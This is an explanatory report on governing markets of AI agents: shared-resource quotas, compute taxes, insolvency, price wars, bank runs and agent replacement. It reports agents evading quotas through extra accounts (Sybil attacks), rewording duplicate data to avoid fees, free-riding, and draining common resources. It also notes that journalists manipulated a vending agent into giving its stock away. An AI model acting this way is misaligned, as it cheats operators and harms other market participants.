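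Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) criticises this certification scheme for giving Google back some of the discretion that the Commission's draft had taken away. *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), a working paper from the think tank Bruegel, had judged the draft well targeted. Nobody has yet measured whether either order brings in new competitors. The four-week deadline and the independent certifiers should make delay harder, but much depends on the standards Google writes.

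### Limiting self-preference

Even an open platform can send most business to its own agent. Google was fined €2.4 billion for placing rival shopping services below its own in search results. FitzGerald observes that an agent can steer people less visibly than a search engine can, because it often recommends just one option instead of showing a page of alternatives.

A regulator could test for this by showing an agent pairs of offers that are identical except for the seller. If Amazon's agent chose Amazon's own product in 70 of 100 such pairs, the result would be very unlikely to be due to chance. Real offers are rarely identical, though, and a company can defend a biased choice by pointing to faster delivery or fewer returns. Von Thun would add a duty for agents to act in their users' interests. That duty would also cover agents that favour business partners, which a ban on preferring one's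 own products could miss.

### Spreading the work and taxing computing power

Chiu and colleagues recommend varied job categories, with a separate reputation in each. An operator can set these up without a court case, but must decide how finely to divide the work. If a market with 640 jobs a month has 64 categories, each averages only ten jobs, so agents build records slowly and a newcomer has little to win in any one category. Fewer categories would give newcomers more chances to prove themselves, but would let a strong agent use one good record across more of the market.

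Tomašev and colleagues have proposed a tax on concentrated computing power, a much blunter remedy that nobody has tried in a market of agents. Suppose the government taxes spending on computing above $100,000 a month at 20%. A reviewer that spends $15 on computing for each of 10,000 jobs a month spends $150,000, so each job above the threshold costs it $18. An untaxed rival that spends $17 per job can take some of that work, although it uses $2 more computing each time. The large reviewer can also avoid the tax by splitting into two companies that spend $75,000 each, unless the tax authority treats them as one. The owner of the code-storage site can shut out every rival reviewer, but it may use so little computing power that it pays no tax.

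## Limits that all agents share: capacity, quotas and charges for harm

Many small agents can together exhaust a resource, such as computing capacity, a database or the time buyers have for reading offers, even when none of them is dominant. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that programs collecting web pages to train language models accidentally took down some small code-hosting websites by downloading too much from them. For the same problem within one company, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a team of agents that share a fixed daily allowance of credits for using other programs. An agent that uses fewer credits may simply leave more for the others.

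### One limit, many stable outcomes

A shared constraint limits the total that all agents use, so how much one agent can use depends on how much the others use. The mathematician J. B. Rosen studied games with such a constraint in 1965 (Calderón and Cotrina, 2023, *The generalized Nash game proposed by Rosen*). An outcome is an equilibrium if no agent can do better by changing only its own use within the limit.

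Suppose code reviewers A and B share 10 hours of computing time a day. A gains 10x − x²/2 dollars from x hours, and B gains 6y − y²/2 dollars from y hours. Each extra hour is worth less than the one before, about 10 − x dollars to A and 6 − y dollars to B. With no limit, A would use 10 hours and B would use 6, for a total of 16 hours when only 10 are available.

If A and B each use 5 of the 10 hours, both would like more, but no time is left and neither gains by using less. This split is therefore stable, and so is any other that gives A between 4 and 10 hours. A always gets at least 4 because B has no use for more than 6.

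| A's hours | B's hours | A's gain | B's gain | Total gain | Value of one more hour to A and to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | $32 | $18 | $50 | $6 and $0 |
| 5 | 5 | $37.50 | $17.50 | $55 | $5 and $1 |
| 7 | 3 | $45.50 | $13.50 | $59 | $3 and $3 |
| 10 | 0 | $50 | $0 | $50 | $0 and $6 |

Under a cap alone, the split may in practice depend on whose request arrives first. If A's does, A takes all 10 hours. If B's does, B takes 6 and leaves 4. Both results produce $50, the lowest total of any stable split. *Fair Selection of Generalized Nash Equilibria* (Hall, Nax and Bolognani, 2026) describes a similar problem with software that computes these equilibria, because the one it finds usually depends on where it starts.

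Rosen narrowed the choice with what he called a normalised equilibrium. In its most common form, every agent faces the same price for the shared resource, here $3 an hour. A uses computing time until another hour is worth only $3, which happens at 7 hours, and B reaches that point at 3 hours. This split has the largest total gain, because if an hour were worth more to one reviewer than to the other, moving time to that reviewer would raise the total.

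*Non-Normalized Solutions of Generalized Nash Equilibrium in Autonomous Racing* (2025) reports that the single price is now so standard that many papers assume it without saying so. *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) explains that Rosen's definition also allows prices that differ between agents in fixed proportions. An operator could help B as a newcomer by charging it half of A's price. A would then pay $4 an hour for 6 hours, B would pay $2 an hour for 4 hours, and the total gain would be $58. The operator would have to stop B from reselling its cheaper hours to A.

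Hall and colleagues argue that equal prices are fair only if the agents' gains are on a comparable scale. Suppose the operator collects no money and calculates the split from gains that the reviewers report. If B doubles its figures, the calculated price rises to $4 an hour and B gets 4 hours, which are actually worth $16 to it, instead of 3 hours worth $13.50. If B had to pay, those 4 hours would cost $16 and leave it with no gain, whereas an honest report would leave it with $4.50. But with real payments, a rich principal can outbid a poor one that needs the time more.

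### Quotas, permits and charges

An operator can ration a shared resource in at least four ways, which differ in what the operator has to measure and how agents can cheat.

| Instrument | What the operator must measure | How an agent could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal quotas | How much each owner uses | Open extra accounts, each with its own quota |
| Tradable permits | Each agent's use and the permits it holds | Open accounts to collect free permits |
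| Charge equal to the harm done to others | The cost that each action imposes on others | Disguise a harmful action as a harmless one |
| Small fee on each interaction | The number of interactions | Pack several requests into one message, or deal outside the market |

Equal quotas give A and B 5 hours each and a total gain of $55. This is $4 less than the best split would produce, because A would gain more than B from some of B's hours. Equal quotas are also vulnerable to a Sybil attack, in which one agent uses several accounts. If the operator divides the time equally among accounts and B opens a second one, each of the three accounts gets 3 hours and 20 minutes. B then uses 6 hours, A has only its single share, and the total gain falls to about $46. Quotas therefore work best when the operator knows who owns each account.

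The research archive arXiv introduced a quota per person in October 2026. Researchers post papers there, often before a journal has reviewed them, and volunteer moderators check the submissions. AI tools have made papers much quicker to produce. Monthly submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and the September 2026 papers led to almost 9,000 support requests (Boboris, 2026, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*). The scarce resource is the moderators' time. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, complained that a fairly small share of authors used up too much of it with large numbers of poor papers (Gault, 2026). As a result, good papers could wait for days or weeks.

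arXiv now lets each person submit up to two new papers a month. Rejected papers count too, because moderators have to read them, according to The Insider. A paper with several authors counts only against the one who uploads it, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns uploading. Inventing new authors to get around the limit is harder, because arXiv has required newcomers to get an endorsement from an established author since January.

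Submissions still reached a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The cap may have reduced submissions, since nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it. But a quota per person does not limit the total, because 21,076 people submitting two papers each would be enough to reach 42,152. The cap may be better at stopping a few people from taking most of the moderators' time, which was one of its aims.

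Tradable permits do fix the total. If A and B each start with permits for 5 hours, A can buy 2 hours from B at $3 each. This gives the best split and leaves each $2 better off than under equal quotas. The operator doesn't need to know what an hour is worth to anyone. However, A might also buy permits to keep B out of the market. B's 5 hours are worth $17.50 to B and $12.50 to A, so A would buy them all only if B's absence brought it more than $5 in extra business. A limit on how many permits one owner may hold would prevent this, but the operator would again have to know which accounts have the same owner.

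A charge equal to the harm done to others, which economists call a Pigouvian tax, can also produce the best split. At that split of 7 and 3 hours, each extra hour that one reviewer takes costs the other about $3, so the right charge is $3 an hour. The operator collects $30, which leaves A with $24.50 and B with $4.50. Both are worse off than under equal quotas unless the operator gives the money back. If it returns $15 to each, they end up with the same amounts as they would have by trading permits.

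The operator has to set the charge correctly, though. At $2 an hour, the reviewers would ask for 12 hours, and at $4 they would use only 8. Opening extra accounts does not help an agent if every hour costs the same, but it does if the charge rises with each account's use or if the operator returns the money in equal shares per account.

### Charging for redundant data

Some harm is harder to price than computing time, which is easy to meter. Tomašev and colleagues propose charging agents that fill a shared database with repetitive or useless text, which makes searches less accurate and more expensive for everyone. A program would set the fee by comparing the meaning of each new entry with that of existing, verified entries. The fee would be high for an entry that was 95% redundant and low for new information that others could verify.

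Suppose code reviewers share a database of known software faults, and a duplicate entry adds a hundredth of a cent to the cost of each of the next 10,000 searches, for a total harm of $1. An agent that saves 20 cents by not checking for duplicates has no reason to check if uploads are free, but it does if it must pay $1 for each duplicate it uploads.

This works only as well as similarity measures harm. An agent could reword a duplicate to make it look new, or add invented details, which might do more damage than an unaltered copy. Restricting the low fee to verifiable information helps, but someone then has to verify it.

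Redundancy can also be useful, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge. If two reviewers built on different models report the same fault, the second report is evidence that the fault is real, but a high fee would discourage the second reviewer from filing it. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that a broader version of the charge would need a separate way to estimate the value of information for each kind of problem.

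### A small fee on each interaction

When messages cost nothing, an agent can flood buyers with offers or send the same request thousands of times. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a tiny tax on interactions between agents, modelled on proposals to tax financial transactions.

Suppose a seller makes $10 on each sale and the operator charges one cent per message. If one message in 2,000 leads to a sale, a message earns half a cent on average, so mass advertising loses money. A seller who makes a sale with one message in 100 earns ten cents per message and can easily afford the fee. The operator only has to count messages, and a seller gains nothing by spreading them over several accounts.

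However, useful messages cost as much as spam. A buyer's agent that asked 100 sellers for a quote would pay $1, and most agents in the Magentic Marketplace simulation already contacted too few sellers. On very small jobs, the fees could exceed the value of the trade. An operator could make the first 20 messages a day free, but a spammer could then open more accounts to get more free messages.

### Do agents hold back on their own?

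An operator needs these instruments because agents do not reliably limit themselves. Many experiments test this with a resource that regrows, such as fish, because taking too much now leaves less for later. GovSim, a 2024 simulation by Piatti and colleagues, had groups of language models manage a fishery, a pasture and a pollution problem, and most groups failed to preserve the resource.

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested when such failures begin. Four copies of one model each managed an electricity user that also produced power. The agents shared a reserve that could hold 60 kWh and started half full. Each was told to keep its own supply going and warned that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity for everyone. They could not communicate or see how much the others took.

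The reserve refilled fastest when it was half full. In the hardest setting, it regained about 9.2 kWh a round at that level but only about 5.1 kWh when down to 10 kWh, so a group that took too much soon had even less to share. Together, the agents needed 11 kWh a round from the reserve. At the start, they could have closed the gap by switching off about 1.8 kWh of their combined 40 kWh of night-time demand. Instead, 29 of 30 groups practically emptied the reserve within 24 rounds. They then had to rely on backup power from the grid, almost all of it used in the second half of the run. When the reserve could regain 11 kWh or more each round, the same models kept it healthy.

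Selfishness alone does not explain the collapse. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that selfish players would preserve the reserve with a discount factor of 0.95 but drain it with a discount factor of 0.90. The models behaved like the less patient players, but they may also have planned badly or misunderstood how the reserve refilled. More reasoning cut Gemini's average shortfall below the half-full level from 46% to 10%, but did not help GPT or Grok. These were mostly small, cheap models, so stronger ones might plan further ahead, though that might not help. In a 2025 experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, reasoning models became free riders, which benefit from a common fund without paying into it.

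Restraint also becomes harder to sustain in larger groups. In a simulation by Willis and colleagues, each agent could take either half or all of its equal share of a common stock. If everyone took half, the stock grew back completely. If only one agent took its full share, it doubled its harvest for that round. This reduced the next round's stock by about 16% in a group of four, but by less than 1% in a group of 64.

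Language models wrote the agents' strategies after receiving either a selfish or a public-spirited instruction. Simulated users then tended to copy the choices of higher earners. Groups of four eventually reached 91% on a scale from the worst possible total (0%) to the best (100%), while groups of 64 reached 15%. An operator might therefore split a large pool into several small ones, although agents in one pool could not then use spare capacity in another.

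*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that human communities have preserved common resources with monitoring, enforceable quotas and penalties that grow with repeated offences. Neither Willis and colleagues nor Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested such rules on their agents, so it is unclear how much the rules would have helped.

Agents can also take too little to survive. *Same Method, Different Task* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) reports an experiment in which 540 agents, in groups of four, drew materials from a shared store over eight periods. For a third of the agents, survival depended on how much they took. Each of these agents started with a balance of 50, added whatever it took from the store, up to 36 a period, and paid operating costs of 20 a period. The experiment permanently removed any agent whose balance reached zero. An agent that took 13 every period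 would finish at 50 + 8 × 13 − 8 × 20 = −6, while one that took 14 would finish at 2.

Between 22% and 32% of the agents that faced removal became insolvent, depending on the model. Those running Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 13.4 a period on average, just below the 13.75 they needed. Their restraint helped no one, because the store supplied every request in full, however little it had left. The experiment therefore cannot show whether agents would sacrifice themselves when supplies were really scarce, but the insolvency rule still removed the most restrained agents.

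## What happens when agents fail: insolvency, crashes and unpaid losses

In Downes and colleagues' experiment, the agents that took too little from the shared store went broke one at a time, and nobody else lost money. Failures do more damage when many agents go broke together and leave clients with none to hire, or when a single agent causes more harm than its assets can cover. The remedy depends on the failure, since a short loan may save an agent that is waiting for a payment but does not help a stranger whose data the agent has leaked.

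### Running out of cash

An agent can fail while making a profit. The law generally treats a firm as insolvent if it owes more than it owns or cannot pay its bills on time. A simulation that checks only an agent's cash balance can remove one that owns more than it owes but has not yet been paid.

*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) simulates online retail in which revenue arrives late. An agent starts with ¥100,000 and has a year to run up to four online shops. It pays suppliers in full as soon as they agree on a price. When it sells and ships an item, the platform holds the revenue for nine days and then moves it into a wallet, from which the agent must withdraw it before using it to pay bills. In one example, an order of 40 items costs ¥2,447 and brings in its first cash on day 16. The run ends if the agent's bank balance is negative for ten days in a row.

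Eighteen models each ran the shops five times, and ten of the 90 runs ended in bankruptcy. Qwen3.5-Plus failed in four of its five runs, and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed in two each. Some of these models were strong traders. GPT-5.5 had the third-highest average wealth of all 18 models, even counting its two bankruptcies. Both bankruptcies came on day 17, before any revenue had cleared, so the agent must have overspent by day 8.

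Seventeen runs went into overdraft, for 177 days in total. On 66 of those days, the agent could have covered the shortfall by withdrawing money from its wallet. No tool showed agents how many days in a row they had been overdrawn. A reminder might have saved some of them, but it would not have helped those with stock that nobody wanted. In one run, Qwen3.5-Plus filled four shops in January, could not sell the goods and went bankrupt in May.

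Growth makes late payment more dangerous. Suppose a code-reviewing agent spends $15 on computing for each job, charges $18 and is paid nine days later. If it doubles its work from 20 to 40 jobs a day, it spends $600 a day but still collects only $360, for the older jobs. The shortfall of $240 a day adds up to $2,160 before payments for the extra jobs begin. If the agent has $2,000 in the bank, it runs out of money on the ninth day, even though every job is profitable.

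The market operator could pay sooner, but it holds the money so that it can check the work. Lending against the held payments may be better, since the operator already has the cash and most of the work will probably pass the check. Agents can also keep larger reserves, but those that do tend to earn less. Three models in E-Commerce Bench never let their bank balance fall below ¥15,000, and they finished sixth, tenth and eleventh. The two models that earned the most had the smallest average reserves of the 14 that never went bankrupt.

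### What AI-run shops have shown

The E-Commerce Bench simulation does not charge agents for their own computing, a cost that can exceed a real shop's sales.

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Under its instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. The shop lost money, and its worst loss, according to Anthropic, came from a large purchase of metal cubes that it sold below cost. It also passed up an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online.

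Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared in the second phase. By then the shop ran on newer models, which could see what it had paid for each item and had to research costs and delivery times before quoting a price. People still had to rescue it from bad deals. For example, the agents were ready to fix a price in advance for a large quantity of onions in January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

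Andon Labs ran similar machines elsewhere. By August 2025 it had seven, with total sales of more than $14,000, but none had made a meaningful profit despite regular help from staff, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025).

Andon Labs' larger experiments in 2026 have also lost money. In April, a Gemini-based agent called Mona opened a café in Stockholm with a budget of $21,000. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that by mid-May it had spent over $16,000 and sold $5,700 of food and drink. Mona's purchases included 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Andon Labs suspects that earlier orders had dropped out of the model's working memory. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that in November the café made fewer than ten sales on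 most days, and that on many days the model cost at least as much to run as the café took in.

In San Francisco, an agent called Luna received $100,000 to run a shop. By September, $60,000 was left, according to an SFGATE article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The shop has a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). That comes to $270,000, far more than Luna ever had. Andon Labs signed the lease, so the landlord has little reason to worry about Luna's balance. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs has also arranged protections for the people who work in its shops.

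These shops therefore provide a lot of evidence about how agents lose money, but very little about what happens to their creditors. They are also a hard test of business skill, because many of the office customers were trying to trick the agent. A vending machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom went bankrupt after reporters persuaded the agent running it to give away its stock.

### Price wars that ruin everyone

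Agents that would survive on their own can bankrupt one another. In Agent Bazaar's price-crash experiment, Karten and colleagues had five firms sell the same product for 365 simulated days. Each firm started with $500, paid $1 per unit and $2 a day in fixed costs, and left the market permanently if its cash fell below zero. About 30 customers arrived each day, and each looked at one, three or five randomly chosen firms and bought from the cheapest.

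In simulated markets where customers compared three prices, 87% of firms running Gemini 3 Flash failed, versus 67% of those running GPT-5.4 and none of those running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini firms cut their prices below cost until most went bankrupt. The survivors then raised prices, and the average price ended at 3.4 times cost with Gemini and 3.7 times with GPT. Claude firms settled at about 1.9 times cost. Customers therefore benefited only during the price war. In many real markets such high prices would attract new firms, but the simulation had none.

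Failure was most common when customers compared all five prices. The rules of the simulation explain much of this, because they determine each firm's share of customers:

| Firm | Customers see 1 price | Customers see 3 prices | Customers see 5 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 20% | 60% | 100% |
| Second cheapest | 20% | 30% | 0% |
| Third cheapest | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Two most expensive | 20% each | 0% | 0% |

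A firm gains no customers by undercutting its rivals if customers see only one price, but if they see five, a firm that charges a cent more than the cheapest sells nothing.

Karten and colleagues then told some or all of the five firms to keep their prices above cost whatever their rivals did. When three prices were visible, Gemini's failure rate stayed above 80% with three firms under this instruction and fell to 7% with all five. When five prices were visible, more than 65% of firms failed for every model even with all five under the instruction, probably because the firm with the lowest price still took every customer. The researchers also trained a small model to keep its prices stable, and 68% of its ordinary rivals survived after the training, up from none.

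But an agent that refuses to follow price cuts is also useful to a cartel. Prices in the stable markets ended between 1.45 and 2.69 times cost. An operator would have to decide how large a markup its clients should pay for stability.

The exact failure rates mean little outside the simulation. Each setting had only three runs, so a failure rate of 87% means 13 of 15 firms. The simulation also taxes each firm's cash at 5% a day. A firm that sold nothing would last 250 days on its $500 without the tax, but only about 51 with it. Firms whose savings weren't taxed this way could survive a much longer price war.

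### Runs on a shared borrower

Agents can also cause a collapse by trying to protect themselves. For example, a bank might owe 15 depositors $100 each and hold $300 in cash and $1,250 in loans, which it can sell early for only 70 cents on the dollar. If four depositors withdraw, the bank sells about $143 of loans and can still repay everyone else. If a fifth withdraws, it has about $964 of loans left to cover the $1,000 it still owes. A depositor who fears that five others will withdraw therefore has a good reason to withdraw first.

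*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) tested seven models in three situations. In the first, 15 depositors could withdraw from a bank over 12 rounds. In the second, eight lenders could demand repayment from a borrower whose assets would pay out later. In the third, 15 investors could fund a project that needed 14 of them. Nobody told the agents to cause trouble, and each bank and borrower would have survived if enough agents had stayed.

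The researchers compared three ways to keep agents from leaving. The bank, borrower or project founder could pay agents for a binding promise to stay, or ask for the same promise without payment and let them leave after giving notice. The agents could also form their own coalition. The table gives the share of the 35 runs in each case that failed.

| | No agreement | Paid promises | Unpaid promises | Coalition |
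|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 77% | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Borrower | 83% | 49% | 37% | 43% |
| Project | 23% | 3% | 14% | 14% |

Paying for promises did worst at saving the bank and the borrower. Each payment they promised added to their debts, so they offered few, and fewer agents committed themselves. This method did best at getting projects started, where a delay doesn't destroy anything.

Without an agreement, 26 of the 29 borrowers that failed did so before their first assets paid out. When agents committed more than 45% of the money in the first three rounds, 82% of runs succeeded, compared with 37% when they committed 10% or less. Differences between models may explain part of that gap, since a model that commits readily may also be slow to panic. DeepSeek, for example, saved the bank in all five runs without an agreement, but all five of its borrowers failed.

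Fu and colleagues chose settings in which failure was likely, so 77% is not a forecast for real banks. Their method may also have added withdrawals, because agents gave a probability of leaving and the program then drew the decision at random. An agent that gives only a 5% chance in each of 12 rounds has a 46% chance of leaving at some point, although it might never have left if asked for a plain yes or no. All the agents in a run also used the same model, and a mixed group might panic less uniformly or find agreement harder.

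### Trading halts

An operator can also pause trading for everyone at once. During the flash crash of 6 May 2010, a safety mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in a major stock-index future for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices, and US regulators introduced automatic halts for individual shares. Tomašev and colleagues want similar circuit breakers for markets of AI agents.

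A pause in trading can help by giving new buyers time to arrive, or an engineer time to find the faulty update that made a thousand agents sell. It would do little for the firms in Agent Bazaar, which lost money over many days and would still have fixed costs to pay while the market was closed. There the operator would need to watch for signs of gradual trouble, such as a rise in the number of firms that sell below cost.

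Halts also stop good trades. If a market produces $5,000 of benefit an hour and a crash would cost $100,000, an hour's halt is worthwhile only if it has at least a one-in-twenty chance of preventing the crash. A very sensitive trigger will often halt trading when the chance is lower than that.

The prospect of a halt can speed up a crash, because traders rush to sell before the market closes. In January 2016, China introduced market-wide trading halts triggered by falls of 5% and 7%. The halts closed the market early on two days in the first week, and regulators suspended the rule. Fast agents that know the threshold could start the same rush within seconds. An operator could keep the threshold secret or vary it slightly, but this would make it harder for honest agents to plan.

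### Harm that an agent cannot pay for

The economist Steven Shavell described the judgment-proof problem in 1986. A court can take only what a party has, so a party with few assets has too little reason to be careful.

For example, a code reviewer that owns $40,000 might miss a fault that leaks a client's data and causes $100,000 of harm. A yearly security test costs $3,000 and cuts the chance of a leak from 10% to 5%. The test prevents $5,000 of harm on average, so it is worth doing. But the reviewer can lose at most the $40,000 it owns, so the test saves the reviewer only $2,000 on average, and the reviewer does better to skip it.

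The reviewer also has too little reason to turn down risky work. Without the test, leaks cost $10,000 a year on average, and the reviewer pays $4,000 of that. If the work earns it $6,000 a year, it will keep doing it, even though the work does more harm than good. Its owner can weaken the incentive further by withdrawing the profits every month, because an agent with a balance close to zero can lose almost nothing.

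One of Andon Labs' vending agents came close to this position in 2025. It sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let the customer pay the $1,000 out of the credit. During the same promotion it accepted an order for a Tesla Cybertruck at $1. The agent estimated that it had about $1,001 in its account and had taken orders that would cost about $493,000 to fill. It asked Andon Labs for advice and cancelled the orders. If customers could have enforced those orders against the agent's account alone, the account would have covered about a fifth of a cent of each dollar of cost.

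#### Capital, insurance and owners

A minimum capital requirement gives the agent more to lose. With $60,000 at stake, the reviewer saves $3,000 by doing the test, which just covers the test's cost. It would need the full $100,000 at stake to weigh every precaution correctly. Like a deposit, the requirement ties up money and keeps out small firms, including careful ones. The operator also has to hold the capital or check it often, since the owner could otherwise spend it.

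Compulsory insurance requires less money from a newcomer, which has to pay only the premium. Ignoring the insurer's own costs, full cover would cost $10,000 a year without the test and $5,000 with it, so the reviewer would choose to spend $3,000 on the test. The insurance has to be compulsory because a reviewer that expects to lose $4,000 a year will not pay $5,000 or more to avoid that loss.

This works only if the insurer can tell whether the reviewer ran the test. If it can't, the premium is the same whether or not the reviewer ran it, so the reviewer gains nothing by being careful and insurance makes the problem worse. Code review is a fairly easy case, because the insurer could run the test itself.

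Shared models are a bigger problem. Insurers rely on few customers having accidents at the same time, and Anthropic warns that agents built on similar models may go wrong for similar reasons. An insurer that charges 1,000 reviewers $5,000 a year each collects $5 million a year. If one flaw in their common model causes a leak at every client, the insurer owes $100 million. It would need to limit how many agents it covers on any one model, or buy insurance of its own.

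Owner liability lets a victim claim from the person or company behind the agent. If the owner has at least $100,000 and the victim can find it, the owner has good reason to order the test. Large technology companies would easily meet both conditions. A less scrupulous owner could bring the problem back by putting each agent in a separate company with $40,000.

It would be sensible to make owners liable and to require insurance from those who could not pay a large claim themselves. Capital requirements suit smaller risks, where newcomers can afford them. None of these remedies works for harm so large that neither owner nor insurer could pay, so the operator has to limit what the agent can do.

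### Closing an agent down

Existing law mostly deals with the firm behind an agent. A company can go through bankruptcy, but an agent without legal personhood cannot. If the firm behind a failed reviewer is still solvent, it owes the reviewer's debts, and the operator's contract governs the rest. The table lists five steps for an orderly closure.

| Step | What existing law covers | What nobody has settled for agents |
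|---|---|---|
| Stop new contracts | In a liquidation, an appointed official takes control of the firm | Who may stop a single agent, and how to reach all its copies |
| Withdraw credentials | A principal can end an agent's authority, but may remain bound until others learn of it | Which permissions to cancel first |
| Finish or transfer work | A US bankruptcy trustee can keep some unfinished contracts and reject others | Whether a replacement may receive the old agent's memory and the client's files |
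| Pay creditors in order | Bankruptcy law ranks their claims | How to separate one agent's money from that of others with the same owner |
| Keep the records | Companies must keep accounts for some years | Which logs, instructions and memories to save, and who pays for storage |

The order of the second and third steps matters because a reviewer that loses every credential at once cannot deliver half-finished jobs or hand them over. It would be better to cancel its power to bid, sign and spend immediately, but leave it access to current jobs until somebody has finished or moved them. A reviewer that is cheating should lose all its credentials at once, even if some work is lost. The operator also has to find any other agents the reviewer hired, since they may still be working and running up bills.

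Paying the creditors is a more familiar process. Suppose the reviewer's account holds $1,200, including $300 that the operator holds for clients and must return to them. A lender with a legal claim on the account takes the $500 it is owed, and the closure costs $200. The remaining $200 goes to ordinary creditors, who are owed $1,000 and so get 20 cents on the dollar. The owner gets nothing from the account.

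Records matter most when somebody discovers the harm late. A client may find a leak a year after the reviewer has gone, and without the reviewer's logs nobody can tell whether the reviewer, the model or the client was at fault. Because the logs may contain the client's private code, an independent archive could hold them and open them only for a dispute. The operator could charge the agent for the cost of the archive when it enters the market, while it still has money.

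### Who deserves a rescue

Losses are how a market removes agents that cost more than they produce. An operator that dislikes disruption may want to rescue every failing agent, but a rescue, like the operating subsidy in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, helps the weakest agents most.

Rescues also encourage bad bets. A contract with an even chance of earning a reviewer $1,000 or losing it $1,200 loses $100 on average, so a prudent reviewer turns it down. If the operator covers all losses, the same contract earns the reviewer $500 on average. Lenders also become careless, because they expect to be repaid whatever the reviewer does.

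Walter Bagehot, a nineteenth-century journalist, argued that in a panic a central bank should lend freely to borrowers that are short of cash but otherwise sound, against good security and at a high rate of interest. Under this rule, an E-Commerce Bench agent with enough money in its wallet would qualify for a loan, but one with four shops full of unwanted stock would not. The high rate discourages agents from relying on such loans when they could keep a reserve instead.

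Refusing a rescue is hardest when one agent handles most of the jobs in a market, because its clients would have no other agent to take their work. An operator that has practised moving jobs to other reviewers can let even a large agent fail. The operator can then spend its money on refunding clients and finishing their work, while the agent's owner and lenders bear the loss.

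## How failed agents are replaced and what selection favours

Once an agent has closed, the market operator can leave its place empty or let another agent take it. Simulations usually automate this with a procedure that repeats every few rounds:

1. Charge every agent rent, so that an idle one slowly loses money.
2. Remove any agent whose balance is below zero.
3. Copy a successful agent and alter the copy, or repair the one that failed.
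4. Give the newcomer some work, to find out whether it can pay its way.

The procedure implements in code Alchian's idea of selection without intention. It favours whatever earns money in the market, and it can also change the agents' other traits.

### Paying along a chain

Work often passes through several agents before a client pays for it. In code review, one agent might pick out the suspicious parts of a change, a second might test them and a third might write the report. The client pays only for the report, so the operator cannot easily tell which of the three agents to copy.

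In 1985 the computer scientist John Holland described a solution he called the bucket brigade, after the line of people who pass buckets of water to a fire. Each agent pays the one before it for the chance to continue the work, so money from the final customer travels back along the chain. Holland's agents were simple if-then rules. In the 1990s Eric Baum extended the idea in his Hayek machine, named after the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that prices combine knowledge no central planner could collect. Baum's agents were also simple rules, but they had property rights and built up wealth, and competition determined which survived. *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) replaced the rules with language models.

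An agent in Economy of Minds has a fixed bid, a balance and two sets of instructions, one for deciding whether to take part and one for doing the work. At each step, the highest bidder among the willing agents acts. It pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, or to the operator if it is the first. Suppose the three reviewing agents bid 2, 4 and 5 in turn:

| Agent | Pays | Receives | Gain if the reward is 10 | Gain if the reward is 3 |
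|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Third | 5 | The reward | 5 | −2 |

When the reward is only 3, the third agent bears the whole loss, even if the first agent's poor choices caused it. The loss reaches earlier agents only as later ones go broke. If the third agent's replacement bids 3, the second agent pays 4, receives 3 and starts to lose money too.

Holland let agents bid in proportion to their wealth, but Baum found that adaptive bids can produce speculative bubbles. Qi and colleagues tried several rules and got the best results when each agent's bid stayed fixed. Prices can still adjust as agents enter and leave. Suppose the right to act at some step is worth 6 and the current agent bids 4. It gains 2 each time, grows rich and leaves a copy. Each new agent bids slightly more than its highest rival, so the copy bids 4.1, wins and grows rich in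 turn. This continues until a new agent bids more than 6 and goes broke.

The same rule ensures that every newcomer wins the first auction it enters, so the system tests each one at least once. In a real market, a client would pay for that first test unless the operator used old jobs with known results.

### What Economy of Minds achieved

For mathematics problems, the agents used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and could write only about 128 tokens each on average (a token is a word or part of a word). The population solved 15.9% of the problems before training. After training, it solved 43.9% on average across runs and 57.0% in the best run. A single agent using the same model without the token limit solved 51.9%, so a typical population did worse than the single agent.

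The other comparisons are uncertain too. In financial research, the population improved from 45% to 60%, while a single agent scored 45%. The test had only 20 questions, so the difference was 12 correct answers instead of 9. In chip design, the population beat a single agent with the same model by about 9% on a measure that combines energy use and delay. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) reports that the populations had just 10 to 17 agents and that the team has not yet compared them with single models given the same amount of computing.

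Qi and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. The results for financial research were:

| Version | Average score | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| Without auctions | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| Without copies of successful agents | 33.5% | 60.0% |
| Without repaired versions of failed agents | 26.0% | 40.0% |
| Single agent | 45.0% | 45.0% |

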